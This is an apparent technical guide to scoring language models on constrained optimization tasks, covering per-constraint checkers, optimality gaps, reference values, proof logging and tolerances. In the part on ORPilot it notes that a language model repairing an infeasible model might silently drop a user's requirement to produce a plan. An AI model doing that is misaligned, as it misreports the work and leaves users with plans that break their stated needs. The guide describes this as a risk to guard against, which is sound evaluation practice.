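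When more answers are unreadable, the choice of denominator can decide the result. On one task in Berriche and colleagues' audit, the official script left unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave 2 readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the model's ability, because it scored 70.9% after the researchers standardized the prompt, the generation settings and the rule for reading answers.

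A high failure rate is therefore a reason to look for a fault in the setup before publishing any score. Another benchmark from the audit limited output to five tokens, below the provider's minimum of 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The script searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. When a request fails for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a lost connection, the evaluator should run it again.

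Evaluators can choose whether to allow retries after an unreadable answer. Tso and colleagues allowed three. Retries make sense if the evaluation isn't meant to measure formatting errors, but they give the most help to models that make these errors most often, so the evaluator should also report the success rate on the first attempt. The evaluator should never allow a retry because an answer violates a constraint, since that would give the model extra attempts at the problem itself.

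It helps to count each kind of failure separately, whatever the denominator. Jiang and colleagues treat unreadable answers as infeasible but distinguish format errors from instances the model had not solved when it reached the token limit, which made up 12.6% of failures. A larger token budget might fix the second kind but not the first. Berriche and colleagues also recommend storing the raw outputs, so that an evaluator who corrects the reading rule or changes the denominator can rescore old answers without running the models again.

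## Checking each constraint separately

Once a checker has the decision variables, it is more useful to test each kind of constraint with its own function than to return a single verdict of feasible or infeasible. Each function returns whether the plan satisfies the constraint, by how much the plan misses it, and a human-readable message. Here is the capacity check for the small facility location problem, in Python, with the two lines that run all the checks.

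```python
def check_capacity(plan, data):
    results = []
    for f in data.facilities:
        load = sum(data.demand[c] for c, g in plan.assignments if g == f)
        excess = max(0, load - data.capacity[f])
        results.append({
            "check": f"capacity of {f}",
            "satisfied": excess == 0,
            "amount": excess,
            "message": f"{f} serves {load} units of {data.capacity[f]}",
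        })
    return results

results = [r for check in CHECKS for r in check(plan, data)]
feasible = all(r["satisfied"] for r in results)
```

Every check runs, even after one fails. If the checker stopped at the first failure, the recorded cause would depend on the order of the checks. For example, a plan that overloads one facility and omits one customer would count as a capacity error if the capacity check ran first, and as a missing customer otherwise.

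In the formulation, a closed facility has a capacity of zero, so assigning a customer to it breaks two constraints. The function above uses the facility's full capacity and checks separately for closed facilities, so one mistake produces one message. The same plans are feasible either way, but the number of violations differs.

The amount by which an answer breaks a constraint helps distinguish a near miss from a misreading. In Guo and Bereyhi's power allocation problems, a nearly ideal answer could fail because its total slightly exceeded the budget. Whether a tiny excess should count depends on the tolerance. For a yes-or-no rule, such as the ban on opening f2 and f3 together, a violation counts as 1.

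Amounts and messages also help a model repair its plan if the system lets it try again. Guo and Bereyhi found that such feedback fixed some errors but did not guarantee a valid answer, especially on larger problems. *Vibe Building* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes structural designs and a deterministic program judges them. It recommends reporting a margin for each constraint to help with such repairs. When a language model replaced the program as judge, most of the designs it accepted should have been rejected, even when the judge was a stronger model.

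### Built-in rules and rules that only the prompt contains

Some constraints belong to the problem type. Every problem like the small one requires a facility for each customer and sets capacity limits, so the evaluator can write and test those checks once. Other constraints appear only in one prompt. The car dealership prompt that Tso and colleagues print has three: one center must stay open, two others cannot both operate, and opening a fourth requires opening a fifth. With $y_j$ equal to 1 for an open center, these become

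$$y_a = 1, \qquad y_b + y_c \le 1, \qquad y_d \le y_e$$

A checker written for the general problem type would accept plans that break any of the three. The evaluator can prevent this by going through the prompt phrase by phrase and writing down which check covers each phrase. The list for the small problem is below.

| Words in the problem | Check | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Exactly one … facility serves each customer" | One facility for each of c1, c2 and c3 | Problem type |
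| "open" | Only open facilities serve customers | Problem type |
| "no facility may exceed its capacity" | Load against capacity for f1, f2 and f3 | Problem type |
| "f2 and f3 cannot both be open" | At most one of f2 and f3 is open | This prompt only |
| "minimize total cost" | None, because this is the objective | – |

One sentence in a prompt can contain several rules. For example, a sentence in the dealership prompt requires that exactly one center serve each dealership, that the center be open, and that it lie within 50 distance units. The one-center rule differs from the mathematical formulation that Tso and colleagues give, which lets several centers share a dealership. If their solver used that formulation, some reference values may be lower than the value of any plan the prompt allows.

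Each check should also match a rule stated in the prompt, because otherwise a model can fail for breaking a rule it was never given. Rules that follow from the meaning of the quantities don't need to be stated. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 18 modeling tasks, includes several of these, for example that percentages in a distribution add up to 100 and that a peak is no lower than the average.

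The same benchmark has a task in which a field of solar mirrors must have a rated power of at least 60 megawatts. Comparing the power the model reports with this minimum doesn't show whether the design would meet it. For that, the evaluator has to calculate the power from the design, which the benchmark does where the problem allows it.

Evaluators who generate tasks automatically can produce both the prompt and the check on its answer from the same record. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) filled sentence templates from structured data on 1,132 scheduling problems. Two annotators compared 100 of the prompts with the original data and found no errors in meaning. Zhang and colleagues also turn each requirement into code automatically, but a language model then rewrites the requirements as a conversational request. The rewriting makes the prompts more natural but could change a requirement,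 so human experts review them.

### The verdicts on the three answers

Answers A and C to the small problem pass every check. In A, f3 serves 50 units and f1 serves 40, both within capacity. In C, f3 serves 70 units, exactly its capacity, so the capacity check has to accept equality.

For answer B, which opens f2 and f3, the checker returns these results.

| Check | Result | Amount | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
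| One facility for c1 | Satisfied | 0 | c1 has one facility, f3 |
| One facility for c2 | Satisfied | 0 | c2 has one facility, f2 |
| One facility for c3 | Satisfied | 0 | c3 has one facility, f3 |
| Only open facilities serve | Satisfied | 0 | f2 and f3 serve customers and are open |
| Capacity of f1 | Satisfied | 0 | f1 serves 0 units of 80 |
| Capacity of f2 | Satisfied | 0 | f2 serves 20 units of 50 |
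| Capacity of f3 | Satisfied | 0 | f3 serves 70 units of 70 |
| f2 and f3 not both open | Violated | 1 | f2 and f3 are both open |

B is infeasible because it breaks the one rule that isn't part of the standard facility location problem, so a general-purpose checker for that problem would have accepted it.

### How to score a plan that breaks a rule

Tso and colleagues give no partial credit, so a plan that breaks one constraint scores the same as a plan that breaks all of them. This rewards only plans that someone could carry out, but it doesn't measure how close the failed plans came to meeting every constraint. On hard problems, every model may score zero, so the scores can't be used to compare them.

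An evaluator could instead score a plan by the share of constraints it satisfies, but that share depends on how the evaluator counts them. Here are some plans for the small problem, scored by the eight results in the table above and by the four rules behind them.

| Plan | Feasible | Share of 8 results | Share of 4 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| B | No | 87.5% | 75% |
| Only f3 open, serving everyone | No | 87.5% | 75% |
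| Nothing open, nobody served | No | 62.5% | 75% |

An empty plan scores 75% under one method of counting, the same as B, because it can't overload anything and so passes most checks. Sharma and Sharma face this problem when they count violations per assignment made, so they also report coverage, the proportion of required assignments that the model produced.

A high share of satisfied constraints can also consist entirely of easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on setting the output of generators in a power grid. Each model satisfied roughly 55% to 60% of the constraints. On a grid with 14 connection points, QwQ-32B kept generators and voltages within their limits essentially every time, but power balanced at only 0.4% of the points. A feasible plan must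 balance at every point, so at most 0.4% of the model's readable plans could have been feasible.

Bernier and colleagues also used the share as part of the reward in further training. On the 14-point grid, one model's voltage score rose from 98.4% to 99.9% while its power balance score fell from 3.9% to 1.4%. The training worked better on a 30-point grid, where the same model's power balance score rose from 10.6% to 24.6%.

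The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues score each travel plan by averaging a realism score, which gives partial credit, with a pass-or-fail score for the user's own requirements. GPT-5.2 scored 85.8 out of 100 on this average, but only 35.0% of its plans passed every check. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on the average than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (66.1 to 62.8), but 13.8% of Qwen3-Max's plans were fully correct, compared with 11.3% of o3's.

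Weighted penalties add a charge to the objective for each violation. If $v_k(x)$ is the amount by which plan $x$ misses constraint $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight, the score to minimize is

$$f(x) + \sum_k w_k \, v_k(x)$$

Such a score rewards getting closer to feasibility, but the weights decide how much a violation counts. In the small problem, serving everyone from f3 costs 180 and exceeds its capacity by 20 units. At a penalty of 5 per unit, the plan scores 280, which is better than the best feasible plan's 300. The penalty has to be more than 6 per unit for the infeasible plan to score worse. Violations are also measured in different units, so adding an excess of 20 units to a broken ban means little unless someone has set a penalty for each.

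Penalties make sense for soft constraints, which are preferences that a plan may break if it takes a stated penalty. A plan must meet every hard constraint. In Sharma and Sharma's nurse rosters, hard rules use words such as "must", while soft rules use phrases such as "should avoid" and come with a numerical weight. The soft penalties make up the objective, and a roster is feasible if it meets all the hard rules. If a prompt gives a rule without a weight, the evaluator should treat the rule as hard instead of inventing a weight.

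Some benchmarks combine feasibility and quality in one number. Feng and colleagues measure gaps on a scale from 0 to 1 and give every infeasible solution the worst value, 1. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives infeasible plans zero and scores feasible ones relative to an expert's solution. The average score is therefore the share of plans that are feasible times the average quality of those plans. A score of 0.8 can mean expert-level plans on 80% of tasks and infeasible plans on the rest, or plans at 80% of the expert's level on every task, so readers need both factors.

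For most purposes, the best headline figure is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint, with a separate pass rate for each kind of constraint listed below it. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) reports results for travel plans in roughly this way.

### What the separate checks found in ConstraintBench

GPT-5.2-pro had the best overall feasibility, 65.0%, but results differed enormously between the ten domains. The averages below cover all six models.

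| Domain | Average feasibility | Worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 65–100% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 65–95% |
| Order fulfillment | 79.2% | 70–90% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 60–95% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 55–85% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% | 65–70% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 10–80% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 5–70% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 0–25% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0–5% |

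The overall figures depend heavily on the last two domains. Without them, GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility would be 80.6%.

The checks recorded 4,314 violations, which Tso and colleagues sort into four categories, with 145 left over.

| Category | Domains | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood problem structure | Project planning, crew assignment | 2,758 | 64% |
| Invented names | Bin packing | 691 | 16% |
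| Failure on a specific rule | Vehicle routing, portfolio, shift scheduling | 615 | 14% |
| Budget or capacity exceeded | Facility location, order fulfillment | 105 | 2% |
| Unclassified | Various | 145 | 3% |

The categories closely follow the domains. All 2,758 violations in the first category come from two of the ten domains, with 1,412 in project planning and 1,346 in crew assignment. The 64% therefore mostly reflects those two domains and is not an estimate of how often models misunderstand optimization problems in general. Long plans with many checks also contribute more violations. The 110 infeasible runs in project planning averaged about 13 violations each.

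The error messages are more informative than the totals. In project planning, most were about a task's duration being too short, for every model and on nearly every task. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misread how durations work, though a fault in the prompt or the checker could produce the same uniform pattern. Violations in crew assignment were more varied, with 38 types, including tasks with too few hours and unbalanced workloads. In bin packing, models put items into bins that did not exist, such as "b2-1".

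The third category is closest to the mistake in answer B. Models built valid delivery routes but ignored customers' time windows, or chose a profitable portfolio without the required 25% in defensive assets. Missed time windows were the most common violation in vehicle routing, with 29 cases. That domain had 70 infeasible runs, so other errors must account for many of them. In facility location, most violations came from opening more facilities than the budget allowed.

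### Why another benchmark found far higher feasibility

In the same month, February 2026, Jiang and colleagues published results that seem almost the opposite, from NLCO, their benchmark of 43 problem types. The strongest models they tested date from late 2025, slightly before the newest ones in *ConstraintBench*. NLCO also doesn't let models use solvers. It has small, medium and large sets, each with 50 problems of each type. A delivery or travel route, for example, has 5 to 10 stops in the small set, 11 to 15 in the medium set and 16 to 25 in the large set.

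| Model | Feasible, small | Feasible, medium | Feasible, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.9% | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 70.4% | 58.1% | 48.9% |

NLCO's checker sorts violations by pattern, such as an invalid tour, an exceeded budget or an item not placed in any group. Broken timing rules, which include precedence and overlapping jobs, accounted for 31.7% of failures, although timing rules appear in only 9 of the 43 problem types. Budget and capacity rules appear in 17 types but accounted for 9.2%. These percentages pool failures from all the models, so they mostly reflect the weaker ones, which failed far more often.

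The choice of models doesn't explain the difference between the benchmarks, because o4-mini was tested on both. Its answers were feasible on at least 92.5% of NLCO problems at every size, but on 50.5% of *ConstraintBench* tasks. Unreadable answers don't explain the difference either, since o4-mini gave only two of them in *ConstraintBench*. Leaving out project planning and crew assignment raises its *ConstraintBench* rate to 63.1%, which is still well below its NLCO rate.

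A likely cause is that NLCO uses textbook problems with their standard rules, which models have probably seen many times in training, while *ConstraintBench* adds rules specific to each scenario. Problem size may also matter, but Tso and colleagues do not state how large their problems are. Faulty prompts or checks also remain possible in the domains where nearly every plan failed.

More rules also mean more chances to fail. If a plan has to pass $n$ independent checks and passes each with probability $p$, it is feasible with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$, that is 90% for 10 checks but only 37% for 100. Real constraints aren't independent, though, and some large sets are easy to satisfy. In a job shop, running one operation at a time satisfies every rule, although the schedule may be slow. Sharma and Sharma's job-shop problems have about 700 constraints on average, and GPT-5.5 produced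 feasible schedules for 98% of the problems. Their university timetabling problems average 157 constraints, and it produced feasible timetables for 5%.

### Results from later in 2026

Newer models rarely break a short, fixed set of rules. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 320 boards three times each without tools. Every plan was legal and complete, but the shortest possible plan was on average only 75% to 83% as long.

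In August, Sharma and Sharma reported that models still had trouble with longer lists of rules. GPT-5.5, released in April, produced feasible schedules for 84.0% of 470 plainly worded scheduling problems. Its rate fell to 61.5% on the same problems after the researchers reordered the constraints, renamed the entities and rephrased the sentences. Over 90% of the drop came from projects with limited resources, which are closely related to the project planning tasks that almost every model failed in *ConstraintBench*. In one family of these projects, GPT-5.5's rate also fell with project size, from 57% with about 30 activities to 4% with 90 or more. The models ran at default settings and had to output only the schedule, so more reasoning might have raised the rates.

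Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, giving them coding tools and a simulated client. A task counted as feasible only if the agent's plans passed every test case. In results published in October, the share of tasks counted as feasible ranged from 45.2% to 88.4%, while the quality of feasible plans was between 96.9% and 101.0% of the expert's. Grok 4.6 had the best overall score, 13.45 points below the expert's, and infeasible plans accounted for about 86% of that shortfall.

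## Recomputing the objective and comparing it with a reference

The evaluator recomputes the objective by applying the cost formula to the decision variables and the original problem data. For the small facility location problem, a short function is enough.

```python
def total_cost(plan, data):
    fixed = sum(data.fixed_cost[f] for f in plan.open_facilities)
    service = sum(data.unit_cost[f] * data.demand[c]
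                  for c, f in plan.assignments)
    return fixed + service
```

The claimed total isn't an input, so it can't affect the result. The function gives these totals for the three answers.

| Answer | Fixed costs | Service costs | Recomputed total | Claimed total | Feasible | Gap to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 50 + 80 | 320 | 300 | Yes | 6.7% |
| B | 150 | 70 + 60 | 280 | 280 | No | None |
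| C | 190 | 70 + 40 | 300 | 190 | Yes | 0% |

Scoring the claimed totals would have ranked A as optimal, although it costs 20 more than the best plan. C is optimal, but its claimed total of 190 equals its fixed costs alone, so the model probably left out the cost of serving customers. B's claimed total of 280 is correct, but the plan is infeasible, so it gets no gap. Because 280 is below the proven optimum, even an evaluator who had forgotten the rule about f2 and f3 would have reason to look for a missed constraint or a faulty reference.

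The objective should be recomputed from the original data because a solver, like a language model, may have worked on a slightly different problem. In *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) ran solvers on vehicle routing problems where travel times vary. One solver used simplified travel times, and some of its routes were feasible with those times but not in the original problem. The researchers therefore checked every route against the original problem and recomputed its objective before counting it.

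### The gap formula

Let $z$ be the recomputed value and $z^*$ the reference value. The optimality gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{z - z^*}{|z^*|} \ \text{ for minimization}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{z^* - z}{|z^*|} \ \text{ for maximization.}$$

The gap is positive when the plan is worse than the reference and negative when it is better. Answer A has a gap of 20/300, or 6.7%. A plan that earns 460 when the best possible profit is 500 has a gap of 8%.

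Tso and colleagues use this formula, but Feng and colleagues use a different one, the primal gap. *Solving the Aircraft Disassembly Scheduling Problem* (2026) gives its full definition. It is 0 if both values are zero, 1 if they have opposite signs, and otherwise

$$\frac{|z^* - z|}{\max(|z^*|, |z|)}$$

Because the primal gap never exceeds 1, one terrible plan can't dominate an average. The two formulas nearly agree when the gap is small (A's primal gap is 6.25%), but they diverge as it grows. Feng and colleagues report an average primal gap of 77% for a neural network solver on their hard traveling salesman problems. A single tour with a primal gap of 77% is 4.3 times as long as the best known tour, which is a gap of 335% by the first formula.

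### Signs, units and references near zero

The formula divides by the absolute value of the reference because some objectives are negative. If the best plan has a net cost of −100 and another has −80, the second plan is worse by 20. Dividing by −100 would give it a gap of −20%, as if it were better than the best plan.

Adding a constant to both values changes the gap, as Rascoussier and colleagues point out, although changing their units, for example from dollars to cents, does not. Suppose the best portfolio returns 12% and a model's portfolio returns 10%. The gap is 16.7% if the objective is the return, but only 1.8% if the objective is the final value of each dollar invested, 1.12 against 1.10. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the objective includes before computing any reference values.

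The gap is undefined when the reference is zero. This can happen in a staff rota problem whose objective is the total penalty for broken preferences, if some rota breaks none. Jiang and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by replacing the denominator with $\max(|z^*|, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If $\varepsilon$ were one millionth, a single penalty point would produce a gap of 100 million percent. They average the logarithm of 1 plus the gap, which would reduce this to about 14. Even so, one such result among GPT-5.1's roughly 2,100 feasible answers on small problems would more than double its average of 0.0056. With the primal gap, one penalty point against a reference of zero gives a gap of 1, the same as an infeasible plan. Reporting the plain difference in penalty points is better for these instances.

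### Results that are too good

Some benchmarks discard the sign of the gap. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025), which evaluates optimization models written by language models, divides the absolute difference between the two values by the size of the optimum. If a checker had missed the ban on opening f2 and f3 together, this formula would give B a gap of 6.7%, the same as A. A plan with an impossibly low cost would look like an ordinary plan that costs slightly too much. This is a serious weakness when evaluating optimization models, because leaving out a constraint is an easy mistake and can make the objective look better than the true optimum.

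*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 problems for which models design algorithms, compares a solution's value with the best known value and divides the smaller by the larger. When lower values are better, a solution 10% below the best known value scores 0.9, the same as one about 11% above it. Algorithms written by models beat the best known solutions on three of the problems, so this formula gave them lower scores for larger improvements.

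Tso and colleagues keep the sign in their definition of the gap but drop it when they calculate quality as 100 × (1 − |gap|), so a plan that appears 5% better than the proven optimum would get a quality of 95%. Replacing negative gaps with zero is no better, because B would then be scored as optimal.

If a plan passes every check and beats a proven optimum by more than rounding can explain, there is a mistake in the constraint checks, the recomputed objective or the reference. The evaluator should stop scoring that task for every model until the mistake is found, because it graded all the other answers with the same checker and reference. Even without such a result, the checker may be incomplete. An infeasible plan that costs 310 could pass because of the same missing check and go unnoticed. If the reference solver and the checker both omit the ban, the reference becomes 280 and B gets a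 gap of zero.

How far a valid plan can beat the reference depends partly on the solver's stopping rule. According to Gurobi's manual page *MIPGap*, the solver by default stops and reports an optimal result once the difference between its best solution and its bound is below 0.01% of the solution's value. On a cost of $1 million, a plan could therefore beat an "optimal" reference by up to $100 without any error. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* adds that a better solution within this margin may or may not exist.

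### Proven optima, best known values and baselines

The same gap means different things with different kinds of reference.

| Reference | What a gap of zero means | What a negative gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Proven optimum | No feasible plan is better | There is an error, unless the gap is within tolerance |
| Best known value | The plan is as good as any on record | The plan may be a new record |
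| Heuristic baseline | The plan is as good as one ordinary method's | The plan beats that method |

Evaluators should label each reference value with its type. The test files for SCIP, a solver from the Zuse Institute Berlin, use labels such as "=opt=" for an optimal value, "=best=" for a best known one and "=inf=" for an infeasible instance. The scripts report "better" when a run improves on the best known solution and "fail" when the solver's bound rules out a known feasible solution.

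A best known value may be far from the optimum, and it can change. After their experiments, Rascoussier and colleagues updated 54 of their 212 reference values, which removed all the negative scores but didn't change the solvers' ranking. They accept both updated references and references frozen before the experiment, as long as nobody pools scores based on different versions of the references.

A heuristic baseline is the weakest of these references. Sun and colleagues spent about 30 minutes per problem choosing and tuning a conventional solver, and gave it 10 seconds per instance. On their scale, 1 means matching the reference on every instance. These solvers averaged 0.797, and the best agent averaged 0.842. Infeasible solutions and program errors scored zero, so the averages don't show how much of the gap to 1 came from poor plans.

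### How close counts as optimal

Many benchmarks count an answer as optimal if its gap is below some threshold. Tso and colleagues use 0.1%, but they also give results for higher thresholds. The percentages below are shares of all runs, and the last column is the highest share that any threshold could produce. Project planning and crew assignment, where few plans were feasible, have no separate rows, but the last row includes them.

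| Domain | Within 0.1% | Within 1% | Within 5% | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production mix | 56.7% | 72.5% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Shift scheduling | 42.5% | 51.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 34.2% | 34.2% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| Bin packing | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Order fulfillment | 10.8% | 36.7% | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Portfolio | 10.0% | 28.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Facility location | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% |
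| Vehicle routing | 0.0% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| All ten domains | 17.1% | 24.4% | 38.1% | 53.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.1% to 5% more than doubles the overall share, from 17.1% to 38.1%. It also changes which domains look hard. Portfolio problems have a lower share than bin packing at 0.1%, but nearly four times its share at 5%.

Job-shop scheduling and bin packing have the same shares at the 0.1% and 1% thresholds, probably because their objectives are often whole numbers. If the best plan uses 10 bins, the next best uses 11 and has a gap of 10%, so any threshold below 10% gives the same result.

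Facility location is the most puzzling case because it has the highest feasibility of any domain, yet none of its 102 feasible plans came within 0.1% of the reference. The closest had a gap of 0.80%, and the median gap was 9.41%. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models opened cheap facilities and assigned customers to nearby ones without working out the exact trade-offs. The mismatch between the prompt's one-center rule and their formulation could also make some reference values unattainable, though it probably can't explain a median gap this large. Running the solver's own solutions through the checker with that rule enforced would show whether the mismatch affects the reference values.

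The average quality of a model's feasible plans does not show how often it finds an optimal one. Feasible plans from GPT-5.2-pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 95.2% and 94.8% of the optimal objective on average, but GPT-5.2-pro found an optimal plan on 30.5% of tasks and Gemini on 8.5%. Evaluators should publish both figures, and preferably the full distribution of gaps from the optimum.

An evaluation also needs to specify whether its threshold applies in one direction or both. *FrontierOR* (2026), which compares programs written by language models with Gurobi on large problems, counts a feasible solution as good if its signed gap is at most 1%, so a solution that beats Gurobi passes however large the improvement. This makes sense if the reference is only Gurobi's best result so far, but if the reference were a proven optimum, the rule would pass results better than the optimum, which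 are impossible.

### Evidence that no better plan exists

Recomputing C's cost proves that a feasible plan costs 300, but it doesn't prove that no cheaper plan exists. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, calls these two statements the halves of an optimality claim, and only the first comes with a plan that anyone can inspect.

Solvers support the second half with a dual bound, which for a minimization problem is a lower bound on the cost. In the small problem, at least two facilities must open, and the cheapest permitted pair has fixed costs of 160. Each of the 90 units costs at least 1 to serve, so no plan can cost less than 250, and C is at most 50 above the optimum. Considering the two permitted pairs separately raises the bound to 300, which is the cost of C, so C is optimal. Gurobi similarly divides the problem into smaller and smaller cases and computes a bound for each.

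A lower bound is useful even if it is less than the best known cost. If the best known cost is 300 and the bound is 250, the optimum lies between them. The evaluator can then state how far a plan might be from optimal, which can't be worked out from the gap to the best known cost alone.

A solver's "optimal" status applies only to the problem it was given. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that split large problems into parts. Some of these algorithms build solutions from a limited list of patterns, such as ways to cut a roll of paper. The solver Gurobi may prove that a solution is the best one using those patterns, even though a better solution exists that uses a pattern not on the list. *DecompGym* treats an unproven claim of optimality as an error even if the value happens to be optimal, because the claim may lead users to stop searching. The same standard makes sense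 for language models, because a claim of optimality is unsupported without a bound, even when it is correct.

Solvers also make mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) found that Gurobi wrongly claimed optimality nine times, on four instances, and that an exact version of SCIP gave four wrong results. Proof logging, in which a solver records its reasoning for a separate program to check, revealed the errors.

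*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can write such a log when it runs in exact mode. Each step derives a new constraint from earlier ones by a simple rule. For example, if trucks that hold 14 units each must carry 90 units, there must be at least 6.43 trucks, and since the number of trucks is whole, at least 7. The last steps establish the bound. A separate program checks every step, and one of the checkers has been formally verified.

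The approach also applies to planning problems. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), the planning system returns a plan and a certificate that no lower-cost plan exists. The certificate checker starts from the original task and takes the plan's cost from a separate validator, not from the planner.

Checking can take longer than solving. Pandey had 121 results about the smallest circuits that compute certain functions, and checked the second half of each claim. A simple counting argument was enough for 10 of them, and an independent program accepted proof logs for the other 111. The median log was about 1 megabyte, but the largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check. Checking typically took 1.9 times as long as solving for these results, and almost six times as long in the hitting-set experiments. An evaluator has to do this checking only once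 per task, when preparing the reference values.

A checked proof still depends on the mathematical model matching the original problem. *RPX* (2026) certifies that one optimization model is a valid reformulation of another, but the translation from the original wording has to be validated separately. If the model omits the ban on opening f2 and f3 together, a solver can produce a valid proof that the optimum is 280.

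### Evidence that no plan exists

A model may also answer that a problem has no feasible plan. One feasible plan disproves this, but proving it means ruling out every plan.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, asked models whether the points of a graph could be colored with three colors so that no two connected points matched. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.79% of the impossible graphs but only 5.89% of the possible ones, because it called nearly everything impossible. With reasoning enabled, those scores rose to 100% and 28.33%. Newer models may do better, but this one would have scored almost full marks on a test with only impossible problems. Evaluators should therefore include both possible and impossible problems and ask for evidence.

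Infeasibility is sometimes simple to show. For example, if total demand exceeds total capacity, no plan can serve everyone. But a problem that passes this test may still be infeasible, and failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave Gurobi 60 seconds per instance on a problem from quantum computing, and it proved infeasibility for only 17.2% of the infeasible instances. If the solver runs out of time, the evaluator should label the task "unknown" and leave it out of any test of infeasibility claims.

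When a solver does prove infeasibility, it can often trace the cause to an irreducible infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that no plan can satisfy together but that can be satisfied if any one of them is removed. If f1 is again out of service in the small problem, the conflict involves the closure of f1, the ban on opening f2 and f3 together, the capacity limits and the requirement to serve all three customers. Lifting the ban would let f2 and f3 serve all three customers between them. If c2 did not have to be served, f3 could serve the other two customers, whose demand is exactly its capacity of 70.

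Gurobi's *GRBcomputeIIS* notes that a problem can have several such subsets and that the one it returns may not be the smallest. An evaluator who asks a model to name the conflicting constraints should therefore accept any set that a solver confirms is infeasible, even if it differs from the solver's own. The subset can take a long time to compute and be hard to interpret on large problems with whole-number decisions, according to Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements*.

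These subsets also help find mistakes in the tasks themselves. When a draft task for *ConstraintBench* was infeasible, Tso and colleagues gave the conflicting constraints to the agent that had written the task so that it could revise it.

Repairing an infeasible optimization model automatically is riskier when the requirements come from a user. *ORPilot* (2026), a tool that turns business problems into optimization models, asks its language model to revise the optimization model whenever the solver reports that no solution exists. This helps if the language model wrote a constraint incorrectly. If the user's requirements contradict each other, no faithful revision can succeed, and the language model might drop a requirement to get a plan. *ORPilot* proposes distinguishing the two cases before trying again and, if the requirements conflict, telling the user which ones.

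## Tolerances, rounding and exact arithmetic

The small facility location problem contains only whole numbers, so a checker can test its constraints exactly. Most real problems contain decimals, and their checkers usually allow a tolerance, an amount by which a plan may miss a numerical condition and still pass.

Without a tolerance, a checker can reject correct plans. Most programs store numbers in binary floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits and can't represent 0.1 exactly. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so a checker without a tolerance would reject a plan that assigns demands of 0.1 and 0.2 to a facility with a capacity of 0.3. Models also round the numbers they write. A model that divides a portfolio equally among three funds may write 0.333 three times, which adds up to 0.999 instead of 1.

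Reference solutions have the same problem, because solvers use tolerances too. By default, Gurobi allows a solution to violate a constraint by up to 0.000001 and treats a variable as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of one. MIPLIB, a standard collection of solver test problems, comes with a solution checker that uses exact arithmetic but still applies tolerances, because it has to check the output of ordinary solvers.

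A tolerance also lets slightly infeasible plans pass, and some of these score better than any feasible plan. A single answer from a language model will rarely benefit from this, but a search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the best-scoring ones often will, because the score doesn't distinguish a real improvement from one gained by breaking a constraint by a millionth.

### Absolute, relative and integrality tolerances

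Suppose a constraint requires $a \le b$. A checker with an absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$ accepts an answer if $a \le b + \varepsilon$, while one with a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$ accepts it if $a \le b + \varepsilon |b|$.

The meaning of an absolute tolerance depends on the units. A tolerance of one millionth is a millimeter if distances are in kilometers, but a nanometer if they are in millimeters. A relative tolerance avoids this but grows with the limit, so a tolerance of one millionth on a $10 billion budget permits an overspend of $10,000. It is also zero when the limit is zero, so a checker loses it by rewriting "load ≤ capacity" as "load − capacity ≤ 0". A common compromise for a limit $b$ is $\varepsilon \max(1, |b|)$, which is absolute for small limits and relative for large ones.

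An integrality tolerance, which lets a nearly whole number count as whole, can have much larger effects. The facility location formulation limits the load of facility $j$ to $C_j y_j$, where $C_j$ is its capacity and $y_j$ is 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. If $C_j$ is a million units, a solver can set $y_j$ to 0.00001, which counts as closed, and still send 10 units through the facility for a hundred-thousandth of its fixed cost. To catch this, the checker should round such variables to whole numbers before testing every constraint. A language model can write exactly 0 or 1, so its answers need no integrality tolerance.

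### Strict inequalities

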